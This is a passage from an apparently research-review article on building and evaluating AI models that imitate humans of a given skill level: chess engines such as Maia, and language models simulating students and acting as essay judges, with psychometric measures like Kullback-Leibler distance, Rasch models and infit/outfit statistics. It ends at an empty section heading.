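Experienced chess players are not especially good at judging which positions cause errors. In an online quiz, 720 participants from chess forums saw pairs of positions and picked the one in which White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the statistical model, which relied mainly on the proportion of bad moves.

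Some positions had recurred thousands of times, so Anderson and colleagues could plot the blunder rate against rating for a single position. The rate was flat in several of the most frequent positions and rose with rating in several others, although one would usually expect stronger players to blunder less. In the published examples of a rising rate, the player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so they had no strategic reason to give the win away.

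In item response terms, these positions have negative discrimination, meaning that better players do worse on them. On AI benchmarks, a wrong answer key often causes this, but the tablebase answers here are all correct. Better players can therefore do worse on a valid item, and a faithful model of human play should make more mistakes on some positions as its stated rating rises.

### Maia: predicting the move a person would play

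Chess websites have long created easier opponents by limiting how many moves ahead an engine can look. This lowers the engine's rating, but McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, found that it doesn't produce the mistakes weaker players make. They measured move matching, the share of positions in which a program picks the move the human played. They used about 500,000 positions from each of nine rating bands, leaving out opening moves and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock.

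Fifteen versions of Stockfish with different search limits matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version, including those meant to play badly, matched strong players better than weak ones. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, reached 46% at best, and each of its versions matched players of all levels about equally well. An engine can thus get the same results as a beginner while making different mistakes, much as Model B had an ordinary score with an unusual pattern.

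Maia uses the same kind of neural network as Leela, but it was trained on human games to predict the next human move. The researchers trained nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. Maia chooses its move without looking ahead because even a small amount of search lowered the rate at which it matched human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

| Program | Rating band it matches best | Move matching there |
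|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |
| Stockfish, 1 move deep | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, 15 moves deep | 1900 | 41.1% |

In the Stockfish rows, a "move" is a move by one side. Each Maia network was most accurate near its own skill level. Maia also predicted large mistakes better than Leela did, though all the programs predicted mistakes less accurately than good moves.

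A match rate near 50% is better than it sounds. If half of all players at some level choose the most popular move in a position, even a perfect predictor will be right only half the time in that position. Nobody knows the highest possible average match rate, because measuring it would require many people's choices in every position.

Always playing the most popular move also removes many of the errors that make players weak. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the others split evenly between three different mistakes. A program that plays the most popular move will play the best one every time. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that Maia 1100 has a rating of about 1600 on real chess sites, and this effect probably helps explain why. To make mistakes as often as people do, the program would have to pick moves at random according to their predicted probabilities,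 and its errors would then vary from game to game.

### Maia-2: one network for every level

Training the networks separately could also make their moves inconsistent across skill levels. In a given position, Maia 1300 might play the right move, Maia 1400 might blunder, and Maia 1500 might play the right move again. People don't normally improve like that, so a teacher couldn't use the sequence to show a student what to learn next.

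*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that receives the position and both players' rating bands. The ratings affect how the network weighs the features it has found on the board. It was trained on 169 million games at a single speed, rapid (a medium-length format), because Lichess keeps separate ratings for each speed and the same rating represents different levels of skill at different speeds.

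The table shows move matching in percent on the test positions from the original Maia study:

| | Up to 1600 | 1600–2000 | Over 2000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (strongest version tested) | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 40.4 |
| Maia 1100 | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 | 48.8 |
| Maia 1500 | 50.8 | 52.6 | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| Maia 1900 | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 | 51.3 |
| Maia-2 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 | 53.3 |

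Maia-2 beats the best single Maia network by an average of 1.9 percentage points, but in that comparison one network has to predict the moves of players far from its own skill level. Choosing the best of the three Maia networks for each group would give an average of 52.4%, reducing Maia-2's gain to 0.8 points. When trained on data from the same period as the original Maia's, Maia-2 scored 52.7%.

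Maia-2's predictions also depend on the opponent's rating. Changing that rating altered the predicted move in up to 6% of positions, compared with up to 22% for changing the player's own rating.

### How strict is the test of skill coherence?

A skill-conditioned model is coherent if its behaviour changes smoothly and in the right direction as the stated level rises. Tang and colleagues tested this in two ways. They called a model's treatment of a position monotonic if the probability of the correct move increased at every step up in rating, and transitional if the model's first choice switched from wrong to right at some level and stayed right at all higher levels.

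| | Maia | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic positions | 1% | 27% |
| Transitional positions | about 17% | about 22% |

The monotonic test is strict, because one tiny dip anywhere counts as a failure. Nine rating levels make eight steps. If each step had an independent 85% chance of going up, a model would pass in 27% of positions. If the chance were 56%, it would pass in only 1% of positions. This rough calculation suggests that Maia goes in the right direction on slightly more than half of the steps and Maia-2 on most of them, so the gap between the two models is real but less extreme than their pass rates imply.

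A score of 100% on the monotonic test is also the wrong target. Almost everyone recaptures a queen, so the correct probability for that move may be flat near 1 from the lowest rating to the highest. In the endgames where stronger players blunder more, the probability of the best move should fall as rating rises. A model that simply gave the best move slightly more probability at each higher level would pass the test in every position but predict human play incorrectly.

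The transitional test ignores small dips, and Maia-2's advantage on it is much smaller. Among the strongest group of players, 21.7% of positions are transitional for Maia-2 and 20.5% for Maia. It is also unclear what percentage a model should aim for, since a position isn't transitional if the model finds the best move at every level or at none.

Researchers would ideally compare a model's curve with the human one for each position, but most positions have no human curve because, after the opening, a position has usually occurred in only one game. The recurring endgames that Anderson and colleagues studied are an exception. For those endgames, researchers could check whether the model's blunder probability follows the recorded human rate at each rating, including in positions where that rate rises with rating.

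Elsewhere, researchers can pool positions. For example, they could collect all the moves that a model gives a 30% probability for players rated 1500 and check whether players at that level chose them 30% of the time. This would show whether the probabilities are right on average, but it could miss errors in individual positions that cancel out.

### From Maia-2 to Maia-3

Newer models match more human moves, partly because they use more than the current position. The figures below are for 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, which are faster than rapid ones:

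| Model | Move matching |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Allie | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Allie, from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text. It also predicts how long people think and when they resign. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which has less than a quarter as many parameters as Allie. Maia-3 receives the current position and the seven before it, and removing the earlier positions substantially reduced its accuracy.

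Earlier positions help because people follow plans, so each move depends on the ones before it. Regan's formula nevertheless treats consecutive moves as independent. GPT-3.5 also had the earlier moves as input, which may be why it did better than Maia-2 despite being a general language model not designed for chess.

Maia-3 represents a rating as a blend of two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and the other for 5000. At 1500, the blend is 70% of the first list and 30% of the second. A small change in rating therefore makes a small change in the input. This encourages the model's play to change gradually with rating, but checking whether it plays like humans at each level requires comparing it with human games.

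*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) lets a user set the level of play with a written prompt. It leaves a strong chess network unchanged and adds a language model that adjusts the network's choices to fit the prompt. In the paper's example positions, the probabilities of the leading moves followed clear trends as the stated rating rose, with some local fluctuations.

UniMaia has two weaknesses as a stand-in for a person. Small changes in the prompt's wording can noticeably change its play. It also partly returns to stronger play when the prompt states a rating far below those in the training data, probably because the underlying network is strong and training included few examples of how to weaken it that much. Song and Hong's simulated respondents also failed to cover the bottom of the human range, though that study used a general language model and a very different task.

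### Does a model that plays badly know less?

When Maia-2 blunders at a low skill level, it may have failed to detect the threat on the board, or it may have detected the threat and played the bad move anyway. Jiao and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases using more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at the lowest level but chose the best move at some higher level and every level above it.

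They first tested for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. For each concept, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect it from the network's internal activity. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and for a typical concept the standard deviation across rating levels was only about 0.6 percentage points. Probes trained at one level also worked well at the others. The network therefore contained information about these concepts whether it was playing like a beginner or an expert.

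Jiao and colleagues then checked whether that information was enough to support better moves. They retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's final internal state into move probabilities and contains 8.2% of its parameters. They did this separately for each of 71 concepts and tested each retrained layer on new positions involving the same concept.

| | Original network | Retrained output layer |
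|---|---|---|
| Best move found, ratings below 1200 | 14.4% | 82.8% |
| Best move found, ratings 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 91.2% |
| Blunders at levels where the original network was still failing | 52.5% | 8.0% |

The new layer might simply have learned to correct the low-rating states it saw in training. To check, the researchers trained another version only on the network's states at the highest rating, and it still found the best move 80.0% of the time at ratings below 1200. In a separate test, they left the output layer unchanged and amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept, which raised the figure from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%.

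So a model can make human-like errors without human-like ignorance. A beginner may leave a queen open to capture because they never noticed the attack on it. Maia-2, set to the same rating, can make the same move even though its internal state represents the attack, and a small change to its last layer is usually enough to make it save the queen.

The experiment makes recovery look somewhat easier than it would be in an ordinary game, where the relevant concept isn't known in advance. The researchers trained each output layer on positions where one known concept mattered, and tested it on positions involving that same concept. On positions about other concepts, the retrained layers did worse than the original network in every rating band above the lowest. The researchers also excluded positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every level, so the experiment doesn't show how much is recoverable in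 those.

Some of the result is unsurprising, because Maia-2 analyses the board before the rating has any influence. Facts about the board are therefore available at every rating. Some kinds of knowledge may still depend on the stated rating. When Tang and colleagues used probes on the same model in 2024, they found that the engine's overall evaluation of a position was easier to read from the network at higher ratings. Simple facts, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen, were equally easy to read at all ratings. The 172 concepts are facts about the current board, so testing them doesn't show whether the network represents long-term plans or overall judgements differently at lower ratings.

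This distinction matters for the simulated students that some researchers use to test teaching methods. A simulation might choose a student's wrong answers without the gap in knowledge that caused them, and then respond to an explanation in a way no student would. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that language models imitate weaker people by the same mechanism, since nobody has measured their knowledge and stated skill as precisely as is possible in chess.

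### Illegal moves by general language models

General language models can make errors that no human record contains. Chess websites reject illegal moves, so there is no rating at which a certain share of moves is illegal. In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested 13 language models in more than 800 games and several separate exercises. On 1,000 positions taken from those games, they measured how often each model chose a legal move and how often it chose one of the engine's top three:

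| | Legal, no list given | Legal, with a list of legal moves | Top three, with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 99.6% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 100% | 32.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 97.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 96.2% | 13.4% |
| Random legal moves | – | 100% | 14.8% |

Maia 1100, which had no list, always chose a legal move and picked one of the top three 78.3% of the time. Even a small rate of illegal moves adds up over a game. If each move independently has a 98% chance of being legal, a player has only about a 45% chance of making 40 legal moves in a row.

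Not knowing the rules doesn't fully explain these errors. When Liu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to name the piece on a given square and list its legal moves, it named every piece correctly, and 99.2% of the moves it listed were legal. But when it had to choose a move, more than one in six of its choices were illegal. Maia-2 shows a similar gap between what the network represents and what it plays, though DeepSeek-R1 had not been asked to play badly.

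None of the 13 models beat Maia 1100 in a game, and some had lower ratings than a player that chose legal moves at random. DeepSeek-V3, which was given a list of legal moves, had a rating of 1553, close to the random player's 1524. These ratings come from a separate pool of players in which Maia 1100 was rated 2220, so they aren't comparable with Lichess ratings. DeepSeek-V3 didn't necessarily choose its moves at random, because a model can play sensibly for a while and then lose by failing to give a valid move.

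The models' scores also varied widely on chess puzzles, each of which required an exact sequence of moves. Maia 1100 solved 74.6%, o3 solved 55.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 14.0%, and GPT-4.1 solved 7.2%. The language models are from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how well current ones play.

Training can remove many of the illegal moves. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chess discussions and games, then rewarded it for moves that Stockfish rated highly. When the model wasn't given a list of legal moves, the share of its moves that were legal rose from 9.8% to 87.6%. But this training rewards the best move in every position, unlike Maia's, which rewards the move a person chose even if it was a blunder.

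## Whether language models make the mistakes of people at a given level

Outside chess, researchers seldom have records of many people of known skill answering the same problem. School tests come closest, and researchers have used them to study both weak and strong models. A weak model may score like a child simply because it isn't very good, so researchers check whether it also makes the same mistakes as children. A strong model would have to answer well below its ability, so researchers tell it to answer as a learner and check whether its answers resemble a learner's.

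### Weak models and less able children

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada with 22 models that take text and images. The six multiple-choice tasks covered maths, vocabulary, sentence understanding, theory of mind (working out what a character in a story believes or feels), matrix reasoning (completing a pattern of images) and mental rotation.

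The tests gave harder items to abler children, so the children who saw a fractions question were not typical of the whole group. Tan and colleagues therefore sorted the children into bands of similar ability and compared each model with each band separately. They ran each model at least ten times per item and measured how far its spread of answers was from the children's with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

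$$D = \sum_o d(o)\,\ln\frac{d(o)}{m(o)}$$

Here d(o) is the share of children in the band who chose option o, and m(o) is the share of the model's runs that chose it. Suppose 50% of the children in a band chose the right answer, A, while 30% chose B, 15% chose C and 5% chose D:

| Model's behaviour | A | B | C | D | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same spread as the children | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 0 |
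| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.24 |
| Right as often, but prefers D to B | 50% | 5% | 15% | 30% | 0.45 |
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.7 |

The third model is as accurate as the children, but its answers are further from theirs than random guesses are, because its most common mistake is one that few children make.

The distance of 12.7 is largely arbitrary. The formula divides by zero when a model never chooses an option that some children chose, so Tan and colleagues added 10⁻¹² to every option's share of the answers. A larger constant would have made the distance much smaller. Small samples also inflate the distance. A model with exactly the children's probabilities has a 60% chance of never choosing D in ten runs, and a typical result of five As, three Bs and two Cs gives a distance of about 1.2 rather than 0.

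The distance also penalises a model heavily for leaving out children's mistakes but only lightly for making mistakes that no child makes. If 80% of children choose A and 20% choose B, a model that always chooses A gets a distance of 5.0. A model that chooses A in 60% of runs, B in 15%, and C, which no child chose, in 25% gets 0.29.

On maths, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the larger models were closer to the more able children and the smallest models to the less able ones. On vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the distance depended mostly on the particular model and changed little across ability bands. On mental rotation, every model scored near chance, and the distances were low and similar throughout.

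The resemblance on the first three tasks may come from guessing rather than shared misconceptions. Less able children probably guess more, and a small model's answers may be close to random on items it can't do. Guessing alone would give both groups similar spreads of answers. The fairest comparison would be with an invented test-taker that has the model's accuracy but spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options.

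Other results in the study also suggest that the models resemble children only to a limited extent. Within each task, the items that were easier for children were usually easier for models too, but the correlations were small. Relative to their overall maths results, children were better than models at addition and worse at multiplication and fractions. One small model, Qwen 0.8B, scored between 27.9% and 57.0% in maths depending on the prompt's wording, so a different prompt might have made it resemble a different group of children.

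### One imaginary pupil

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) treats a model's answer probabilities as those of one imaginary test-taker. It covers 18 open-weight models and two sets of four-option questions. The first set has 549 questions on reading, history and economics from NAEP, the US national school assessment, and the second has 504 reading questions from Cambridge English exams.

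Large models put almost all their probability on one option, while people's answers are spread out. The researchers corrected for this with temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 3, a model that originally gave 97% to one option and 1% to each of the other three gives about 60% to the first and 13% to each of the others. They chose the T that made each model best match the human answers and then tested it on those same answers, so the results are a best case.

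The invented test-taker gave the right option the same probability on every question in a set and split the rest evenly among the wrong options, so it had no information about individual questions. Only a few of the largest models were clearly closer to people than this test-taker was, and only on the easiest Cambridge questions. The models' preferences among wrong options therefore matched people's poorly.

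The researchers then compared the probabilities that models gave to the right answers with item curves for human test-takers. NAEP publishes 3PL parameters for its questions, with the average pupil's ability set at 0, so the curves give that pupil's chance of answering each question correctly. For a question with a discrimination of 1, a difficulty of 1 and a guessing parameter of 0.25, the chance is 45%. A model that resembles the average pupil should give the right option a higher probability on questions where the pupil's chance of success is higher. Pupils' actual success rates correlated almost perfectly with the curves, but the models' probabilities correlated only weakly. On some fourth-grade history questions the correlation was significantly negative, meaning that models tended to give the right answer a higher probability when pupils found the question harder. Neither the size nor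 the family of the model made a clear difference. The curves also predict how weaker pupils would perform, so the method could test whether a small model resembles a weaker pupil more closely than the average one.

### Telling a strong model to be average

In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) also used NAEP questions, 489 of them, but told 11 models to answer as an average pupil in a given grade. They estimated Rasch difficulties from the share of pupils who got each question right and converted each model's ability into a percentile among pupils, with the 50th percentile as the target.

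| Model | Grade 4 reading, no role | Grade 4 reading, as a pupil | Grade 8 maths, no role | Grade 8 maths, as a pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 99.3 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 99.9 | 24.5 | 99.7 | 93.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.7 | 61.8 | 70.8 | 11.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.3 | 67.9 | 43.5 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.2 | 5.2 | 99.3 | 22.5 |

The instruction had almost no effect on o3-mini. Qwen2.5-7B overshot in reading and did little better than random guessing, which would put it at about the 4th percentile. LearnLM, which Google tuned for teaching, was no more reliable than the general models. No combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil in every grade and subject.

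Even a percentile of 50 would be weak evidence of pupil-like errors, because a Rasch ability doesn't reflect which questions a model missed.

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) measured both the scores and the items missed. It used 71,789 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 gave to 750 reading questions. The pupils in the half used for evaluation averaged 68.7%, while six models told to answer as a typical fifth-grader averaged between 95.6% and 98.5%.

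Lowering a model's average score to match pupils' is easy, but it doesn't ensure that the model tends to get the same questions wrong. When Balog and Bakken randomly changed right answers to wrong ones until the averages matched, the correlation between the simulated and real difficulties of the questions was close to zero. Li and colleagues likewise warn that making a model's answers worse or more varied is not enough to show that it simulates students faithfully.

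Balog and Bakken's own method limits what the model can remember. In one version, the model reads the text, writes down at most four facts, and then answers the questions from those facts alone. In the other, it sees each question first and picks at most two facts that seem relevant to it. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Simulated pupils | Gap in average score | Correlation with pupils' difficulty |
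|---|---|---|
| Told to act as a fifth-grader | 27.9 points | 0.241 |
| Four facts from one reading | 3.7 points | 0.301 |
| Two facts picked for each question | 23.8 points | 0.455 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 points | 0.409 |
| Another group of real pupils | 2.6 points | 0.895 |

Neither version did well on both measures. The best correlation is only slightly above that of random guessing. Guessing probably does so well because a guesser is right half the time on true-or-false questions but seldom on questions with several boxes to tick, which pupils also found hardest. Calculating the correlation separately for each format would be a fairer test.

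The memory limit doesn't seem to reproduce how a child reads, either. When Balog and Bakken kept random facts instead of the most important ones, the results were about as good. They claim only that limiting the amount of information brings the answers closer to pupils'.

### Could generated answers replace a pilot test?

Test developers normally try out new questions on people, which is slow and expensive. Song and Hong compared the decisions a developer would make using their 1,300 simulated Korean adults with those supported by the 6,245 real ones. Each of the 14 self-rating questions, half about computers and half about mobile devices, had four possible answers from "not at all" to "very much".

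A developer would first check targeting, or whether the questions suit the respondents' ability. The average simulated person was far above the level of the computer questions, so the developer would add harder ones. The average real person was close to that level, and 14.2% of real people but no simulated people chose the lowest answer to all seven questions, so the scale also needed easier ones.

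Simulated people chose "not at all" in 0.18% of their answers about computers, compared with 21.5% for real people. The developer would then naturally merge the two lowest answer categories. In the real data, merging them would raise the share of people at the very bottom of the scale, whom the test cannot tell apart, from 13.7% to 25.8%.

Infit, a fit statistic that should be about 1, was below 0.70 for 12 of the 14 questions when Song and Hong scored the simulated answers on the human scale, but at least 0.80 for every question in the human data. The simulated answers were therefore too regular on most questions, as well as in individual people's response patterns. But Cronbach's α, the usual measure of whether a test's questions give consistent results, was 0.94 for the simulated computer data and 0.97 for the human data, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the problem.

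More information about each person helped only a little. Simulated people whose descriptions said they had not used the internet in the past month chose "not at all" for 17% of the computer tasks and the next category up for 75%. Real people who reported not using the internet in the past month chose "not at all" for 78%.

Song and Hong conclude that generated answers should not be the only basis for changing the categories or the range of people a test covers. Generated answers may still be useful alongside human ones. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review, describes a study in which an equal mix of the two gave more accurate item calibration.

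These are self-ratings, so even a perfect match would reproduce only people's beliefs about their skills. The results can't show whether a simulated person with a low rating would fail at a task, or what mistake they would make. But a model that describes almost everyone as fairly competent is unlikely to simulate the errors of the least skilled.

### Does a simulated novice keep expert knowledge?

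When Maia-2 played like a beginner and ignored threats on the chessboard, its network still represented them. Researchers have found signs of something similar in conversations with simulated students, which show knowledge they shouldn't have. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, therefore propose that developers specify what a simulated learner knows, how its errors are structured, and whether its knowledge changes with teaching.

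A model may not follow a written specification. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied 130 conversations in which teachers practised on simulated primary-school pupils, each with a written profile of knowledge and misconceptions. Across the three teaching scenarios, 37% to 67% of the departures from the profile involved knowing too much, such as using a method the pupil hadn't learnt. Another 8% to 12% involved inappropriate self-awareness, such as a pupil recognising their own misconception. Xu and colleagues chose only conversations that contained at least one departure, so these figures don't measure how often simulations fail.

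They then recreated situations in which a simulated student had known more than its profile allowed. In a subtraction scenario, GPT-5.3-chat broke the profile again 61.7% of the time when it received only the teacher's last question, and between 70% and 90% of the time when it also received the earlier conversation. Testing a simulated student with isolated questions can therefore make it look more faithful to its profile than it is. More reasoning didn't reliably help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 broke the profile slightly less often on isolated questions but more often in conversation.

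More capable models generally did better, but the test favoured the other models over GPT-5.3-chat. It used only situations in which that model had already failed, so GPT-5.3-chat would probably have looked worse than an equally faithful model.

Another approach is to see what makes a simulated student give up a mistake. Someone who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will calculate 82 − 25 as 63. An explanation of borrowing should help, but advice about a different mistake shouldn't. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, turned this into a Selective Flip Score:

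$$\mathrm{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

Each F is the share of cases in which the model switches to the right answer. F_T is for feedback on the actual misconception, F_M for feedback on a different one, and F_G for a bare statement that the answer is wrong. These are some of the results on arithmetic problems:

| Model | F_T | F_M | F_G | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
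| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

The models corrected themselves almost as often after irrelevant advice as after relevant advice. Most likely, any criticism prompted them to solve the problem again using their full knowledge.

The prompt gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so they might have failed to maintain the misconception only because they hadn't identified it. To check this, Do and colleagues had the models explain the wrong answer first. Several models, particularly the stronger ones, gave a coherent explanation that matched the misconception and then abandoned it at the first correction.

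No pupils took this test, so nobody knows what score would be realistic. A real pupil who is told only that 63 is wrong may check the sum and notice the mistake, which would keep the score well below its maximum of 1.

Fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour raised Qwen3-4B's score by 0.56 on the arithmetic problems and by 0.25 on a set of multiple-choice maths questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples, so this shows that a model can learn to keep a wrong answer, but not that it keeps one for as long as a pupil would.

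Simulated novices also sound like experts when they think aloud. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems. They gave GPT-4.1 a student's latest remark and asked it to continue as a novice. After a remark as short as "Two atoms", it reconstructed the whole problem and solved it in several steps. Its estimates of the chance that the student would get the next step right averaged 69%, and 83% when it also had the problem and the student's earlier entries. The students succeeded about 36% of the time. The prompt didn't describe how novices reason, so these results show the model's default behaviour rather than the best it can do.

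### Building the errors in

If assigning a model a role isn't enough, developers can tell it which errors to make. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of bugs from GPT-4 with bugs from students. The distribution of GPT-4's bugs was implausible until the researchers told it which errors were common and how often each occurred. This could be useful for creating exercises, but comparing the output with those same frequencies mostly tests whether the model follows instructions.

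*PS²* (2026) sets a simulated student's level by blending the raw output scores of a stronger and a weaker model, rather than by prompting. It trains the weaker model on errors modelled on human ones, then adjusts the ratio until the blend reaches the target proficiency. This gives finer control over the level, but matching a level, like matching a percentile, doesn't guarantee that the model makes the same mistakes as people.

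### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts with people whose ability the researchers know. Researchers should ideally estimate ability from one set of items and compare errors on another, so that they don't use the same answers both to match a model with a group and to show that it resembles that group. The test should cover several ability levels, because a model that resembles the average pupil may be quite unlike a weak pupil.

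Researchers also need to record which wrong answers people gave, so they can check whether the model's errors resemble people's more closely than those of an invented test-taker with the same accuracy, whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. As the Kullback-Leibler example shows, ten runs per item are too few to estimate how often a model makes a rare mistake. For this comparison, researchers need either many more runs or the model's answer probabilities.

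A simulated class can match a real class's averages even when few simulated pupils make the same mistakes as any real pupil. Suppose a ten-item test covers two rules, with five items for each. Half of a large class knows only the first rule and the other half only the second, so every pupil scores 5 and half the class gets each item right. A simulated class in which each pupil gets a random five items right would have the same scores and item difficulties. But there are 252 ways to get five items right and only two occur in the real class, so fewer than 1% of the simulated pupils would have a real pupil's response pattern. Checking which items pupils miss together would reveal the difference.

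*StudentSim* (2026) trains each simulator on the records of one real learner and scores it on other records from the same learner. As with κ, a realistic benchmark comes from people, in this case how well a second real learner of the same ability predicts the first one's mistakes.

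## Rater models: scoring work that has no single right answer

The methods so far apply to answers that are right or wrong. An essay or a summary has no answer key, so a judge has to score it, and an unexpected score may be due to the work or the judge. If a model that usually writes well gets 2 out of 4 for an essay, the essay may be poor, or the judge may give everyone low marks. Researchers increasingly use language models as judges, so they also need to know whether these models' mistakes are consistent and resemble those of human judges.

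### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Linacre introduced in 1989, adds the judge to the Rasch model. It predicts the log-odds that a judge gives a piece of work the score k rather than the score just below it:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \rho - \delta - \tau_k$$

Here θ is the quality of the work, ρ is the judge's severity, and δ is the strictness of a criterion such as coherence or factual accuracy. The threshold τ_k is higher for scores that are harder to get.

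Suppose the quality is 1 and the other terms are 0. A neutral judge choosing between two adjacent scores gives the higher one with a chance of 0.73, while a judge with a severity of 1.5 gives it with a chance of 0.38. On a four-point scale with thresholds of −1.5, 0 and 1.5, the two judges would score the same essay like this:

| Judge's severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
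| 0 | 2% | 18% | 50% | 30% | 3.1 |
| 1.5 | 18% | 49% | 29% | 4% | 2.2 |

You can't tell from a single score of 2 whether the essay was weak or the judge was severe. But if the judge also scores other essays lower than the other judges do, the fitted model attributes the difference to severity and raises its estimate of the essay's quality.

This works only if judges score some of the same work. If one judge marks all of Model A's essays and another marks all of Model B's, a gap between the two sets of scores could come from the models or from the judges. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) therefore recommends several ratings per piece of work, for example three to five, assigned so that every group of judges shares some pieces with judges outside it.

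### Severity and inconsistency

Suppose one judge always scores essays 1 point too low, and another scores them 1 point too high or too low at random. Both are wrong by 1 point every time. Adding a point corrects all of the first judge's scores, but the second judge's errors can only be reduced by averaging with other scores, because the direction of each error is unknown. This resembles the distinction between bias and variance behind error-incoherence, except that here the standard for a correct score usually comes from other judges.

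Two statistics, infit and outfit, measure how erratic a judge is after the fitted model has accounted for severity. Both use the residual, which is the judge's score X minus the score E that the model expects, and the variance V that it expects around E:

$$\text{outfit} = \frac{1}{n}\sum \frac{(X - E)^2}{V} \qquad \text{infit} = \frac{\sum (X - E)^2}{\sum V}$$

Suppose a judge makes ten pass-or-fail decisions. Nine essays are borderline, each with a 50% chance of passing, and one is excellent, with a 95% chance. If the judge fails the excellent essay, outfit is 2.8 and infit is 1.37. If the judge passes it, outfit is 0.91 and infit is 0.98. As Winsteps' *Fit diagnosis* explains, one very unexpected decision can dominate outfit, while infit gives more weight to decisions where the chance of a pass was close to 50%.

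Both statistics are close to 1 when a judge is about as variable as the fitted model predicts. Higher values mean the scores are too erratic, and lower values mean they are too predictable. Linacre (2002), in *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?*, treats values from 0.5 to 1.5 as useful for measurement and values above 2 as harmful. Values below 0.5 are less harmful but can make the scores look more reliable than they are.

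Trained people don't always stay within this range. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) used 140 English essays that 80 trained raters had scored overall and on ten aspects. Only 12 of the raters had an infit between 0.5 and 1.5 on all eleven scales. That is a strict requirement, since raters with an independent 84% chance of meeting it on each scale would meet it on all eleven only 15% of the time, which matches the observed share.

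The basic model also assumes that all judges are equally consistent and that their severity is constant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. In its model, a judge can be harsher on particular people, become more or less discerning during a session, or let the quality of the previous person's work influence the next score.

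### Halo and central tendency

A judge shows halo when a general impression influences scores that should be separate. For example, a judge might give an elegant essay a high score for factual accuracy without checking the facts. High correlations between sub-scores don't prove halo, because good writers tend to be good at several things. Researchers therefore remove the effect of each essay's overall quality and look for correlations between the residuals.

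Halo, where a rater's overall impression influences the scores for separate aspects, can make a judge's sub-scores look more informative than they are. Bannò and colleagues asked language models for only an overall score, yet those scores correlated strongly with people's scores for aspects such as logic. A strong correlation on one aspect is therefore weak evidence that a judge assessed that aspect.

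Central tendency means avoiding the ends of the scale. A many-facet model can represent it by giving each judge their own thresholds. If the neutral judge's thresholds were −3, 0 and 3 instead of −1.5, 0 and 1.5, the chance of a 4 for the essay above would fall from 30% to 9%, and most of the lost 4s would become 3s. Widely spaced thresholds therefore indicate central tendency. Such a judge scores excellent work too low and terrible work too high, so subtracting a constant from their scores doesn't fix the problem.

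### An audit of twelve AI essay judges

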